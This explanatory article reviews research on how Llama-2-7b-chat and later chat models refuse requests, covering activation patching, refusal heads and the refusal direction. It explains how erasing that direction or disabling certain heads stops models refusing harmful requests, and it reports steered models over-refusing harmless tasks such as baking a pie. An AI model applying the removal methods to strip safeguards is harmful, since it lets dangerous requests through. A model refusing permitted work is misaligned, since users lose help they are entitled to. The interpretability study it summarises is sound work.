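# Arditi and Obeso's 2023 experiments on how Llama-2-7b-chat refuses requests

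## What the experiments set out to explain, and how they were built

*Refusal mechanisms* is a short research post by Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso about how a chatbot refuses a request. Arditi published it under the username andyrdt on 8 December 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers share early results. Chat models usually refuse a request because it looks harmful. For example, when someone asks how to make a bomb, the reply might begin "I cannot fulfill your request." By late 2023 most popular chatbots refused such requests, but researchers knew little about the internal calculations behind these refusals. Arditi and Obeso looked for those calculations in one small model, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. They found six components whose signal could make the model refuse a harmless request to explain how to bake a pie.

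Arditi and Obeso presented their experiments as a first look. They used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained model from its parts, and eventually wanted to find the refusal circuit, the set of parts that together produce the behaviour. They wrote that the early experiments fell well short of that but suggested that the problem is tractable. The problem also mattered in practice, because many jailbreaks, prompts that get around refusal, worked consistently in 2023 without anyone understanding well how.

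Arditi and Obeso did the work in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with a mentor. A student group at the University of California, Berkeley, had started SPAR that spring with 12 mentors, 38 participants and no funding. Arditi and Obeso's mentor was Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the better-known paper that grew out of the post, credits her with first proposing to look for a linear refusal direction, meaning a single direction in the model's internal space of numbers that goes with refusing. The next stage of the work took place at MATS, a more selective mentoring programme, under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. People often mistakenly credit MATS with the 2023 experiments too.

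### How Llama 2 came to refuse

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, then train it further to answer people acceptably. Refusal comes from the further training, for which Meta's researchers described three steps in *Llama 2* (2023). First, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe replies, along with safe replies for the model to imitate. After only a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared several replies to the same prompt and picked the safest, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the chat model was trained to give replies that the second model scored highly. Finally, the researchers put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of risky prompts, collected the safer replies that resulted, and trained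 the model to give those replies without the sentence.

Meta's example of the effect is a request to write a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. An early version of the model wrote the email, while the later version replied "I cannot fulfill your request" and gave a short lecture about honesty. The training sometimes makes the model refuse harmless requests too. This happened on only about 0.05% of Meta's ordinary test prompts, but far more often on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as one asking for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The model was especially prone to this mistake when a prompt contained words like "bomb".

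Nobody wrote a rule for refusing. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model until it gives the desired replies, and we can't tell from a description of the training how those numbers produce a refusal. The model could be using anything from a list of bad words to something more like an assessment of harm.

### From tokens to logits

Llama 2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains transformers for people outside the field, and readers need most of that explanation to follow the experiments.

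The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is often one token, and a rarer word is often split into several. For example, the newer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and each token position has its own. An activation is any internal value the model computes, such as the residual stream at a particular layer and position.

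Each layer of Llama-2-7b-chat contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads copy information from earlier token positions, never later ones, into the residual stream at the current position. The MLP then processes each position separately. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. The first token of a reply therefore comes from the residual stream at the last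 position of the prompt.

Because each component adds its output to a running total, we can ask what a single head contributed. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote the final vector of Llama-2-7b-chat as a sum of 1,057 terms: the initial token vector, 1,024 head outputs and 32 MLP outputs. Their study came out the same month as Arditi and Obeso's and dealt with a simpler behaviour, in which the prompt forbids the model to say a word even when that word is the right answer. About 35 of the 1,057 components were enough to reproduce the full effect, but they worked in varied, messy ways, and Wang and colleagues could not completely work out the attention mechanism of even one of the heads.

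### Activation patching

To find the parts that matter for refusal, Arditi and Obeso used activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure with a question about landmarks:

1. Choose two prompts that lead to different outputs, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
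2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. See whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every place of interest.

Patching shows where in the model the difference between the two prompts affects the output. The result depends on the choice of pair, because patching detects only what differs between them. If the saved run used the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would find where the model represents the language of the prompt, and could entirely miss the components that process landmarks.

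Arditi and Obeso saved the model's activations on a harmful prompt and patched one into a run on a harmless prompt. If the model then refused the harmless request, the patched activation was sufficient for refusal.

Much of the later argument about this work depends on the difference between a sufficient component and a necessary one. A component is sufficient if activating it produces refusal, and necessary if refusal stops without it. Suppose a house has buttons at the front and back doors that ring the same bell. Pressing the front button is sufficient to ring the bell but not necessary, because a visitor can press the back one. The electricity supply is necessary but not sufficient, because turning it on does not ring the bell.

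A patching experiment tests for sufficiency when it copies from a run that refuses into a run that complies, and for necessity when it copies the other way. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If two heads can each trigger refusal alone, disabling one changes nothing, so a test for necessity will miss both. A test for sufficiency will miss both heads if refusal needs them together, because patching in either one alone does nothing. The searches in the 2023 post copy from runs on harmful requests into runs on harmless ones, so they are good at finding components that can trigger refusal alone but could easily overlook components that are necessary but not sufficient.

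An activation from the tenth layer of the harmful run also reflects what the first nine layers computed about the harmful prompt. A head that only passes a signal along can therefore look as effective in this test as the component that produced the signal.

### The 32 prompts

Every prompt in the main experiments has the form "Tell me how to make a {object}." Sixteen name a harmful object, such as a bomb, a gun or a virus, and sixteen name a harmless one, such as a pie, a sandwich or a teddy bear.

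The harmful and harmless prompts share a single sentence frame, and only the object varies. If the harmful prompts had been questions about weapons and the harmless ones commands to write poems, a patch might have carried over the difference between a question and a command, and nobody could have told that apart from harmfulness. A bomb and a pie still differ in more than harm, since only the pie is food. Using sixteen objects on each side helps, because these incidental differences change from object to object while the difference in harmfulness remains.

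The design cannot separate the effect of a harmful request from the effect of a harmful word. In all sixteen harmful prompts, the noun is what makes the request dangerous, and Meta's own tests had shown that Llama 2 could refuse innocent prompts because of a noun. A component that responds to the word "bomb" would therefore behave the same way here as one that responds to dangerous requests. Telling them apart would take prompts that use a dangerous word in a harmless request, such as a request for a bath bomb recipe. The prompts also cover just one kind of refusal. Meta had trained the model to be careful about hate speech and medical advice too, and patching results, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, hold only for the kind of prompt used to produce them.

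Arditi and Obeso wrapped each instruction in Llama 2's standard chat template, which places one marker before the user's words and another after them. The closing marker is several tokens long, so every prompt ended with template tokens that had no content of their own. The experiments used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer can put ahead of a conversation. Because the prompt contained no instruction to be cautious, any refusal had to come from the model's training.

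Patching copies a value from a numbered position in one run to the same position in another, but "teddy bear" takes up more tokens than "pie". Without a correction, position 15 might hold the object in one prompt and a full stop in the other. Arditi and Obeso added filler tokens at the left of the shorter prompts so that the last token of every object, and everything after it, lined up. The earlier tokens of a long object still have no counterpart in a short one. Adewuyi ran into this problem in *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, which repeated the work on Google's Gemma 2 models. Unable to make sense of the results for multi-token objects, Adewuyi switched to single-token ones.

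### The refusal score

A search through hundreds of components needs a number that is quick to compute. Arditi and Obeso took the logits at the last prompt token, just before the reply begins, and subtracted one from another:

refusal score = logit of "Sorry" − logit of "Sure"

A positive score means that the model gives "Sorry" a better chance than "Sure" of opening the reply. The logits in this example are invented:

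| Prompt | Logit of "Sorry" | Logit of "Sure" | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me how to make a bomb. | 14 | 9 | +5 |
| Tell me how to make a pie. | 10 | 14 | −4 |

"Sorry" is e⁵ (about 148) times as probable as "Sure" for the bomb prompt, while "Sure" is e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as "Sorry" for the pie prompt. On the real prompts, the score cleanly separated the harmful instructions, which scored high, from the harmless ones, which scored low.

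Arditi and Obeso plotted their results on a scale where 1 means that the patch fully recovers refusal. Such a scale usually divides the change that a patch causes by the gap between the two prompts' scores. With the same numbers, if a patch from the bomb run raised the pie prompt's score from −4 to +0.5, it would cover 4.5 of the 9 points between the prompts and rate 0.5.

The refusal score compares only two candidates for a single token. If the word "I" had a logit of 19 in the invented bomb example, it would be 148 times as probable as "Sorry" and the reply would almost certainly start with it, but the score would still be +5. Something like this seems to happen in practice, since every outright refusal that Arditi and Obeso printed opens with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The score worked on their prompts because the logit of "Sorry" rose and fell with refusal, even though the model hardly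 ever used the word. Adewuyi, who used the same measure, thought it "quite lossy". In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and their co-authors treat scores of this kind as a proxy and the full reply as the more accurate test.

Later researchers have mostly widened the set of words. The measure in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) pools eight refusal tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "unable", and eight compliance tokens, including "Here" and "Step". This catches "I cannot", but "I" can also begin "I'm happy to help". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures how much an opening reveals in the newer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers scored prompts by the probability that the reply would start with "I can't", and checked the score against 11,000 full replies that people and a language model had labelled. The phrase accounted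 for about 88% of refusals. Yet given one prompt that the model refused and one that it answered, the score ranked the refused prompt higher only about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their labels also show behaviour that an opening word misses, such as answering half of a request and declining the rest, or steering the user towards something else.

Arditi and Obeso partly made up for this by having the altered model write full replies, which they then read. They printed ten of these replies but did not report how many of the full set of prompts the model refused.

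## Six attention heads that could trigger refusal but were not needed for it

Arditi and Obeso first patched the residual stream from harmful runs into harmless ones, one layer and one position at a time, and recorded how much of the refusal score each patch restored.

Arditi and Obeso expected patching to have an effect in two places. In the early layers, patching the object's position replaces "pie" with "bomb", so the model then processes a request for a bomb. In the late layers, patching the last position copies over information that already determines how the reply starts. Neither result explains how the model gets from the word to the refusal.

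The surprising result was at position 17, in layers 5 to 15, where the token is an opening square bracket. This bracket is the first piece of the template's closing marker and has nothing to do with bombs or pies. If patching it brings back refusal, the model must have copied something about the request onto the bracket, and later layers must use it. Something similar happens in newer models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. When this reasoning is switched off, the template leaves an empty space in its place. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies attention heads that focus on this space when the request is harmful and help maintain refusal.

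Only attention heads can copy information between positions, so they were the likely candidates. Patching whole layers of attention at position 17 showed that layers 5 to 10 accounted for most of the effect. Arditi and Obeso then patched each of the 192 heads in those layers individually. Six had a patching score above 0.005, and they called these the refusal heads.

If 1 again stands for full recovery, 0.005 is half a percent of the gap between a harmful and a harmless prompt. Arditi and Obeso chose this cut-off, and a different one would have given a different number of heads. A search like theirs would find components with large individual effects but could miss those with small ones, even if the small effects added up to a lot. In several newer models, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that attention made the largest single contributions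 to the refusal signal, while the MLPs made smaller ones spread over many layers.

### Refusing to bake a pie

When Arditi and Obeso patched the whole residual stream at position 17 in layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". The refusal still mentioned a pie, so the patch had not simply replaced the pie with the bomb.

Patching only the six heads had a weaker effect, and *Refusal mechanisms* says it "kind of" recovers the behaviour. The reply began "I'm happy to help you with your pie-making adventure!" The model then declined to give a recipe with "harmful or illegal ingredients, such as drugs or underage labor", but suggested apple, pumpkin or cherry pie. When Arditi and Obeso doubled the heads' contribution, the reply began "I cannot fulfill your request" and objected to food that might "promote unhealthy eating habits", but still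 ended with tips for a healthy pie.

With the same doubled patch, the model refused to explain how to make a fishing rod, because someone might fish without a licence, or a quilt, because it might be "for a drug lord". It also refused to help make "a teddy bear or any other living being". The model seems to have come up with a reason for each refusal after the patch triggered it. One reader asked whether the model would back down if the user pointed out the flaws in its reasoning. Arditi tried this on the pie conversation with the patch switched off. When told that pies are harmless, the model apologised and declined to help with a pie "high in calories, sugar, or unhealthy fats", then gave more tips for a healthy one. In this example, the earlier refusal was enough to keep the model refusing without the patch.

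These replies suggest that "sufficient" slightly overstates the effect of the six heads. At their normal strength, the heads produced only half a refusal, and full refusals needed twice the signal that the heads send on a real harmful prompt. Arditi also said in 2024 that refusal is generally "quite easy" to induce, and gave the six heads as an example. If many different interventions can trigger refusal, finding one of them is only weak evidence that the model normally relies on it. The evidence for the six heads is somewhat stronger because the patched signal came from real harmful prompts. In what they called preliminary testing, Arditi and Obeso also repeated the analysis with other prompt templates, and four heads turned up every time, so at least those four do not depend on a single sentence about making things.

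### Why removing the heads changed nothing

Another reader asked whether the model would answer harmful requests if the refusal heads were turned down. Arditi replied that they had tried replacing the heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt, and also disabling the heads altogether. In both cases, "the model still refuses strongly". Arditi concluded that there must be "other pathways that trigger refusal".

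One possible explanation is that a harmful prompt produces far more refusal signal than the model needs. In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan measured this in a small Google chat model by setting the refusal signal to different strengths and reading the replies. Clear refusals appeared at a strength of about 6. Harmless prompts normally reached about 4 and harmful ones about 11, which is about 5 more than a clear refusal required.

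We can use Tan's numbers to see how this would work, although they come from a different model. Suppose that a group of heads supplies 1.5 points of the signal (this figure is invented):

| Intervention | Signal strength | Result if refusal needs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the heads' signal to a harmless prompt | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 | Just short of refusal |
| Add twice the heads' signal to a harmless prompt | 4 + 3 = 7 | Refusal |
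| Remove the heads' signal from a harmful prompt | 11 − 1.5 = 9.5 | Refusal |

This explanation fits the half-refusal, the full refusal and the failed removal. It does not require a special backup mechanism, since the other heads and MLPs work as they did before.

A different explanation is self-repair, in which other components do more when one stops working. In the classic example, a model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. When researchers disable the heads that normally supply the name, backup heads take over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether such results are always repairs. It argues that some of the heads that seem to respond to the damage were already pushing against the main signal in the undamaged model.

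Tan reported self-repair in refusal too. When Tan removed the refusal signal at an early layer, it largely came back by later layers. But Tan's measurements show that the model builds up most of the signal between layers 3 and 12. If the signal is removed at layer 5, the later layers may restore it just by adding what they normally add.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for real backups by removing the main components first and then checking which previously unimportant ones become important. Applied to the six refusal heads, this kind of test could show whether other components contribute more to refusal once the heads are removed or were already supplying enough signal.

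Redundancy limits what we can conclude from finding components that trigger refusal. We could not predict refusals by watching the six heads alone, because the model might refuse by another route while they were inactive. Other sets of components may also be able to trigger refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods for choosing the 1% of neurons most relevant to refusal. Across four models, the two sets had only 3% to 6% of their combined neurons in common, yet the researchers could use either set to make a model refuse.

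Some heads seem to be needed. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) identified heads whose removal made Llama-2-7b-chat less safe, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that chat models depend too much on a few such heads. These findings are consistent with the 2023 result, since that search was not designed to find necessary heads.

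### Six kinds of harm?

A commenter on the 2023 post wondered why the model would have six heads for a job that one could do. The commenter suspected that the heads represented six overlapping kinds of harm, or concepts that together make a good test for harm, but also suggested that training might have encouraged redundancy for reliability.

The 2023 experiments could hardly have settled whether each of the six heads responds to a different category of harm, because every harmful prompt asked how to make a dangerous object. The little evidence they give is against the idea, because the six heads' signals were similar enough for Arditi and Obeso to average them into one direction. We could test the idea by giving the model requests involving different harms, such as hate speech, fraud and weapons, and seeing whether different heads respond to each.

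Research on neurons gives some support to the idea that different heads respond to different kinds of harm. In a Qwen3 model, *Faithfulness to Refusal* found that the neurons selected for hate and for crime overlapped by about 45%, and those for medical and legal requests by about 29%. The overlap between either of the first two categories and either of the last two was never more than 13%. The same grouping appeared more weakly in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-2-7b-chat may therefore use partly different components for different kinds of harm, but these results are for neurons in newer models, and the groups are much broader than one kind of harm per head.

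The commenter also expected to find heads that work against refusal, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) later identified such "Refusal Suppression Heads" in reasoning models. Disabling 10% of these heads more than doubled the refusal score, and disabling 3% brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. The 2023 search would have missed such heads because it kept those that pushed towards refusal.

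### The same search on Gemma

Israel Adewuyi's 2024 replication used two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which have roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. Adewuyi again found the expected effects at the object and at the last token. The unexpected signal was at the full stop after the object, in layers 8 to 15, whereas in Llama 2 it had been one token later, at the bracket. Both tokens come just after the request and have no meaning related to its subject, so the Gemma result supports the idea that the model gathers information about the request there.

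Patching the attention outputs at the full stop recovered about 77% of the refusal score, nearly all of it by layer 15. Adewuyi was surprised that attention could not recover the whole effect. Patching the MLP outputs at the object's position recovered about 89%, probably because this changes how the model represents the object.

Eleven heads passed the same cut-off of 0.005, which Adewuyi called arbitrary. Adewuyi then tried to make the models refuse a harmless prompt by adding the signal from these heads to its activations. This failed on the 2B model, and it worked on the 9B model only when Adewuyi multiplied the signal by more than 26, compared with the factor of 2 that Arditi and Obeso used when patching. We can learn little from such a magnified signal about what the heads do in ordinary use. Steering with a "difference vector" worked on both models, so the failure on the 2B model came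 from the signal taken from the heads, not from a general resistance to steering.

The write-up does not make clear which of the two models the eleven heads belong to. It also reports a failure to inhibit refusal "on harmless prompts", but Adewuyi almost certainly meant harmful prompts, since the model does not normally refuse the harmless ones. If so, the attempt to suppress refusal failed with both kinds of signal.

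Tan's study of the older Gemma 2B IT was more discouraging. Tan used three pairs of prompts, each differing by one word, such as requests for a manual for assembling a bomb or a table. Eight heads in the middle layers attended directly from the last token to that word. Patching their outputs from the harmful prompts into the harmless ones recovered 70% of Tan's refusal measure, but when Tan read the replies, the model had refused only the request about the table. Replacing the heads' signal stopped refusals on the three pairs but did not reduce them on a more varied set of prompts. Tan called the project "a largely negative result" and doubted that a neat refusal circuit exists.

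Arditi and Obeso had a similar experience when they continued their own search. In the 2024 forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they and their new co-authors wrote that they had first tried to find the refusal circuit. They worked out a rough outline of the circuit, then turned to studying the direction.

### Detecting harm, then refusing

The most direct successor to the search for heads is a study of six chat models, including Llama-2-7b-chat, by Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*. They too used pairs of prompts that differ by a single word, such as how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. From 51 such pairs, they identified three kinds of component:

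- **Harmful detection heads** read the prompt. For each head, Chu and colleagues measured how much attention the last prompt token pays to the word that differs, and subtracted the figure for the harmless prompt from the figure for the harmful one. The heads with the largest average difference are the detection heads.
- **Safety neurons** sit in the MLPs, so they cannot look back at the dangerous word themselves. They can only strengthen or change a signal that has already reached their position.
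- **Refusal heads**, in their sense of the term, work while the model writes its reply. Chu and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each reply and subtracted the average for helpful replies from the average for refusals. Heads whose output points strongly along the resulting direction count as refusal heads. They scored the safety neurons in the same way.

To test whether the detection heads drive the refusal heads, Chu and colleagues patched only the detection heads' outputs and measured the change in the refusal heads' signal. In Llama-2-7b-chat, patching from harmless to harmful prompts closed 30.3% of the gap in that signal between the two kinds of prompt, and patching from harmful to harmless closed 65.5%. Adding the detection signal therefore had about twice the effect of removing it, a milder version of what Arditi and Obeso saw. Adding it had the larger effect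 in all six models. These percentages describe a signal inside the model, not the share of requests it refused.

They then strengthened the components to see whether the models became safer. Depending on the model, they doubled the output of the top 3% of detection heads and refusal heads, and in some cases also multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. They tested the models against an attack in which a computer searches for a string of text that gets around refusal when added to a harmful request. The average share of safe replies rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, with an average loss of 1.7% on four standard tests of ability. (The separate figures for the six models actually average 70.7%.)

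| Model | Gap closed by removing the detection signal | Gap closed by adding it | Safe replies under attack, before and after strengthening | Harmless prompts refused, before and after strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% | 77% → 98% | 38.8% → 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% | 53% → 87% | 69.4% → 64.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% | 36% → 62% | 31.6% → 48.3% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% | 10% → 18% | 19.7% → 26.2% |
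| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% | 30% → 70% | 18.8% → 28.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% | 53% → 89% | 26.1% → 35.9% |

The last column comes from 1,000 harmless prompts designed to look harmful. Five of the six models refused more of them after the change, with Mistral refusing about 50% more. Llama 2 did not refuse more, but it still refused nearly two thirds of the prompts. Chu and colleagues call the increases modest, but they are a real drawback. Doubling the refusal heads in 2023 had caused a similar problem, the refusal to bake a pie.

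Chu and colleagues also found that removing a small share of the components made the models much easier to attack, and concluded that the circuit is not redundant. This may not contradict the 2023 result, because the experiments were very different. Chu and colleagues removed components of all three kinds and tested the models under attack, when most of them were already failing to refuse about half the time or more. Arditi and Obeso removed six heads and asked plain harmful questions, which Llama 2 refuses very reliably. Spare capacity would be much easier to see in Arditi and Obeso's experiment.

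The 2023 heads act at the bracket, before the model has written a word, and sit in layers 5 to 10 of 32. Chu and colleagues use the same name, "refusal heads", for heads that act during the reply and come later in the network. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that the heads most aligned with a shared refusal direction were mostly in the last fifth of the layers in its Llama and Qwen models. The 2023 heads are probably closer to Chu and colleagues' detection heads, which attend to the prompt and lie mainly in the early and middle layers. The match is not exact, because Chu and colleagues chose detection heads by where they attend, while Arditi and Obeso chose theirs by the effect of patching them.

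*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes a similar sequence in tests on political censorship and harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, a "gate" head in layer 17 attends to the sensitive word, and later "amplifier" heads strengthen the signal towards refusal. Disabling the gate weakened five of the six later heads tested. But the gate directly contributes less than 1% of the final output signal, so a search for the heads with the most direct influence on the output would miss it.

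Frank tested necessity and sufficiency separately by swapping one head's activation between matched prompts in each direction. Even the gate heads had small effects. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Adewuyi had used, the gate accounted for 8.45% of the measured gap in the necessity test and 1.34% in the sufficiency test. A wider intervention on that model's heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29. Frank therefore calls the gate a trigger that depends on the rest of the network, which also fairly describes the six heads Arditi and Obeso found in Llama 2.

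## From six heads to a single refusal direction

Arditi and Obeso also used the six heads to compute a "refusal direction", which mattered more than the heads. For each head, they subtracted the average output on harmless prompts from the average output on harmful ones, leaving what the head adds only when the request is harmful. The six resulting vectors were similar, so they averaged them into one.

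They then steered the model by adding the refusal direction to its activations at the bracket, position 17, in layers 5 to 10. Given a harmless request for how to make a smoothie, the model declined to explain smoothies "or any other food or drink that may be harmful or illegal". Subtracting the direction suppressed refusal in one example. *Refusal mechanisms* gives only one sample reply for each test and no refusal rate, so we can't tell how often either would work.

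Subtracting the direction worked even though disabling the heads had not. This is probably because other components push along the same direction, and subtracting it offsets their contributions too.

### Why the search for a circuit stalled

Arditi, Obeso and their new co-authors learned little from the rough circuit outline they found. A footnote in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted on 27 April 2024, suggests why. Fine-tuning, the later stage of a chat model's training, seems to change the model's weights only slightly and to adjust existing circuits more than it builds new ones. If refusal comes entirely from fine-tuning, there may be no separate refusal circuit to find. Refusal probably doesn't come entirely from fine-tuning, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), cites a 2024 finding by Connor Kissane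 and colleagues that models without chat training already refuse a substantial number of requests. This finding still fits well with the idea that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuits, since it would then be strengthening behavior that was already there.

The team turned from components to features, the properties that a model represents in its activations. They hypothesised that many kinds of harmful requests activate one intermediate feature, something like "should refuse", and that the model writes a refusal whenever this feature is active. The feature would then be both sufficient and necessary for refusal, so adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it should stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

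### Subtracting one average from another

To find this feature, they calculated the difference in means, as in 2023, but applied it to the whole residual stream, so they no longer had to decide which heads mattered. For most models, they measured this difference at the last prompt token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions from public collections, up from 16 of each in 2023. The team used another 32 of each to choose the best direction from the candidates at different layers.

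The new prompts cover many more kinds of harm, but they are less closely matched than the bomb and pie prompts, so the averages may also reflect differences in wording, length and subject.

The formula is:

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

In Llama-2-7b-chat, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. This invented example uses two:

| Prompt | Activation |
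|---|---|
| Bomb | (7, 5) |
| Virus | (3, 7) |
| **Harmful average** | **(5, 6)** |
| Pie | (2, 2) |
| Quilt | (0, 4) |
| **Harmless average** | **(1, 3)** |
| **r = (5, 6) − (1, 3)** | **(4, 3)** |

Suppose a smoothie prompt has the activation (2, 3). Adding r gives (6, 6). To find how far along r an activation lies, we multiply its numbers by the matching numbers in r, add the results and divide by the length of r, which is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The smoothie prompt starts at (2×4 + 3×3) / 5 = 3.4 and ends at 8.4, slightly past the harmful average of 7.6. Adding r doesn't change the activation's position at right angles to r, which may be why a steered model can refuse and still write about smoothies.

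The overshoot illustrates a weakness of plain addition. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. In the April experiments, the team avoided this by setting every harmless prompt's value along r to the harmful average (7.6 in the example), whatever its starting value.

### Thirteen models

The team tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They checked each full reply for common refusal phrases and reported refusal rates, so the evidence no longer rested on a few sample replies.

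Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list five books about machine learning because it "can be used for malicious purposes", and called gamification "not appropriate for educational purposes". Erasing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, so the direction passed the necessity test that the six heads had failed. In April, the team had chosen each model's direction using only the necessity test, so its ability to induce refusal was a separate confirmation.

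The comparison with the heads is a little unfair, though, because disabling six heads leaves the other 1,018 in place, while a direction in the residual stream can carry signal from all 1,024.

Other researchers had already steered models towards refusal. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their vector from multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, ending once with the letter of the refusing answer and once with the letter of the other, and they averaged the difference in activations at that letter. Adding the vector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised the average probability of the refusing answer on new questions from 0.78 to 0.86. According to the April 2024 post, steering against refusal changed multiple-choice answers but did not work on free-form replies.

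Andy Zou and colleagues came closer to the 2024 method in *Representation Engineering* (2023), which argues for making a model's representations, rather than its neurons or circuits, the main object of study. They too compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, and adding their harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Arditi, Obeso and their co-authors acknowledged that this made their success at inducing refusal "unsurprising". They went further by showing a much larger effect, testing whether the direction was necessary for refusal, and covering a wide range of models.

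Arditi and Obeso acknowledged that they did not know how a model computes the direction from a harmful request, or how it turns that direction into a written refusal. They thought a better method might find a cleaner direction, and they were not certain that larger or differently trained models would work the same way. They used the name "refusal direction" for convenience and made no claim about what the direction represents.

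### One direction or many?

The team based its claim that refusal is one-dimensional partly on a plot. Harmful and harmless prompts separated cleanly along the line of greatest variation in the activations, and from a certain layer onwards that line matched the difference in means. The team called this strong evidence, but the data contained two very different groups of prompts, and the line of greatest variation usually runs from one such group to the other. The plot therefore shows that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not whether every kind of refusal uses the same direction.

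Joad and colleagues studied 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech and crime. Others are unrelated to harm, such as declining because a question leaves out necessary information, asks for something the model can't do or assumes that the model has a body. The researchers computed a direction for each category and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

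The directions differ, but a similarity of 0.5 is weaker evidence of something shared than it looks, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the harmless average and the averages for two refusal categories formed an equilateral triangle, the two refusal averages would be as far from each other as from the harmless one. The directions from the harmless average to each of them would still be 60 degrees apart, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5.

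The steering results are better evidence. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, and the unsteered models refused half of them. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of both the harmful and harmless prompts. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B mostly behaved the same way. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which had a weaker effect on Llama and essentially none on Qwen.

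Differences between directions are hard to see once a model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering. The non-safety directions took effect slightly more gradually, and refusals of harmless prompts again rose along with refusals of harmful ones.

The choice of direction affected how the model refused. When steered along the direction for questions that assume it has a body, the model emphasised that it is not human. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. The safety directions produced warnings about harm and illegality, similar to those Llama 2 gave about pies and quilts.

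Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time in the non-safety categories. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's result on a combined pool of prompts, where removing the same direction changed at most about 14% of refusals. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories had a much broader effect, which suggests that the categories share a component that no single category captures well.

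To look for that component, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into many features, most of them inactive at any time. They found a small core of features that recurred across the categories, along with many that appeared in only one or a few. The 11 directions may therefore be different mixtures of features, some of them shared. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tests a simpler explanation, that refusals look related because the prompts have similar wording. It compares 213 matched sets of four prompts: one refused for lack of knowledge, one refused for safety, and a control for each. At every layer, the two refused prompts were less similar to each other than the two controls were, so shared wording is unlikely to explain what the refusals have in common.

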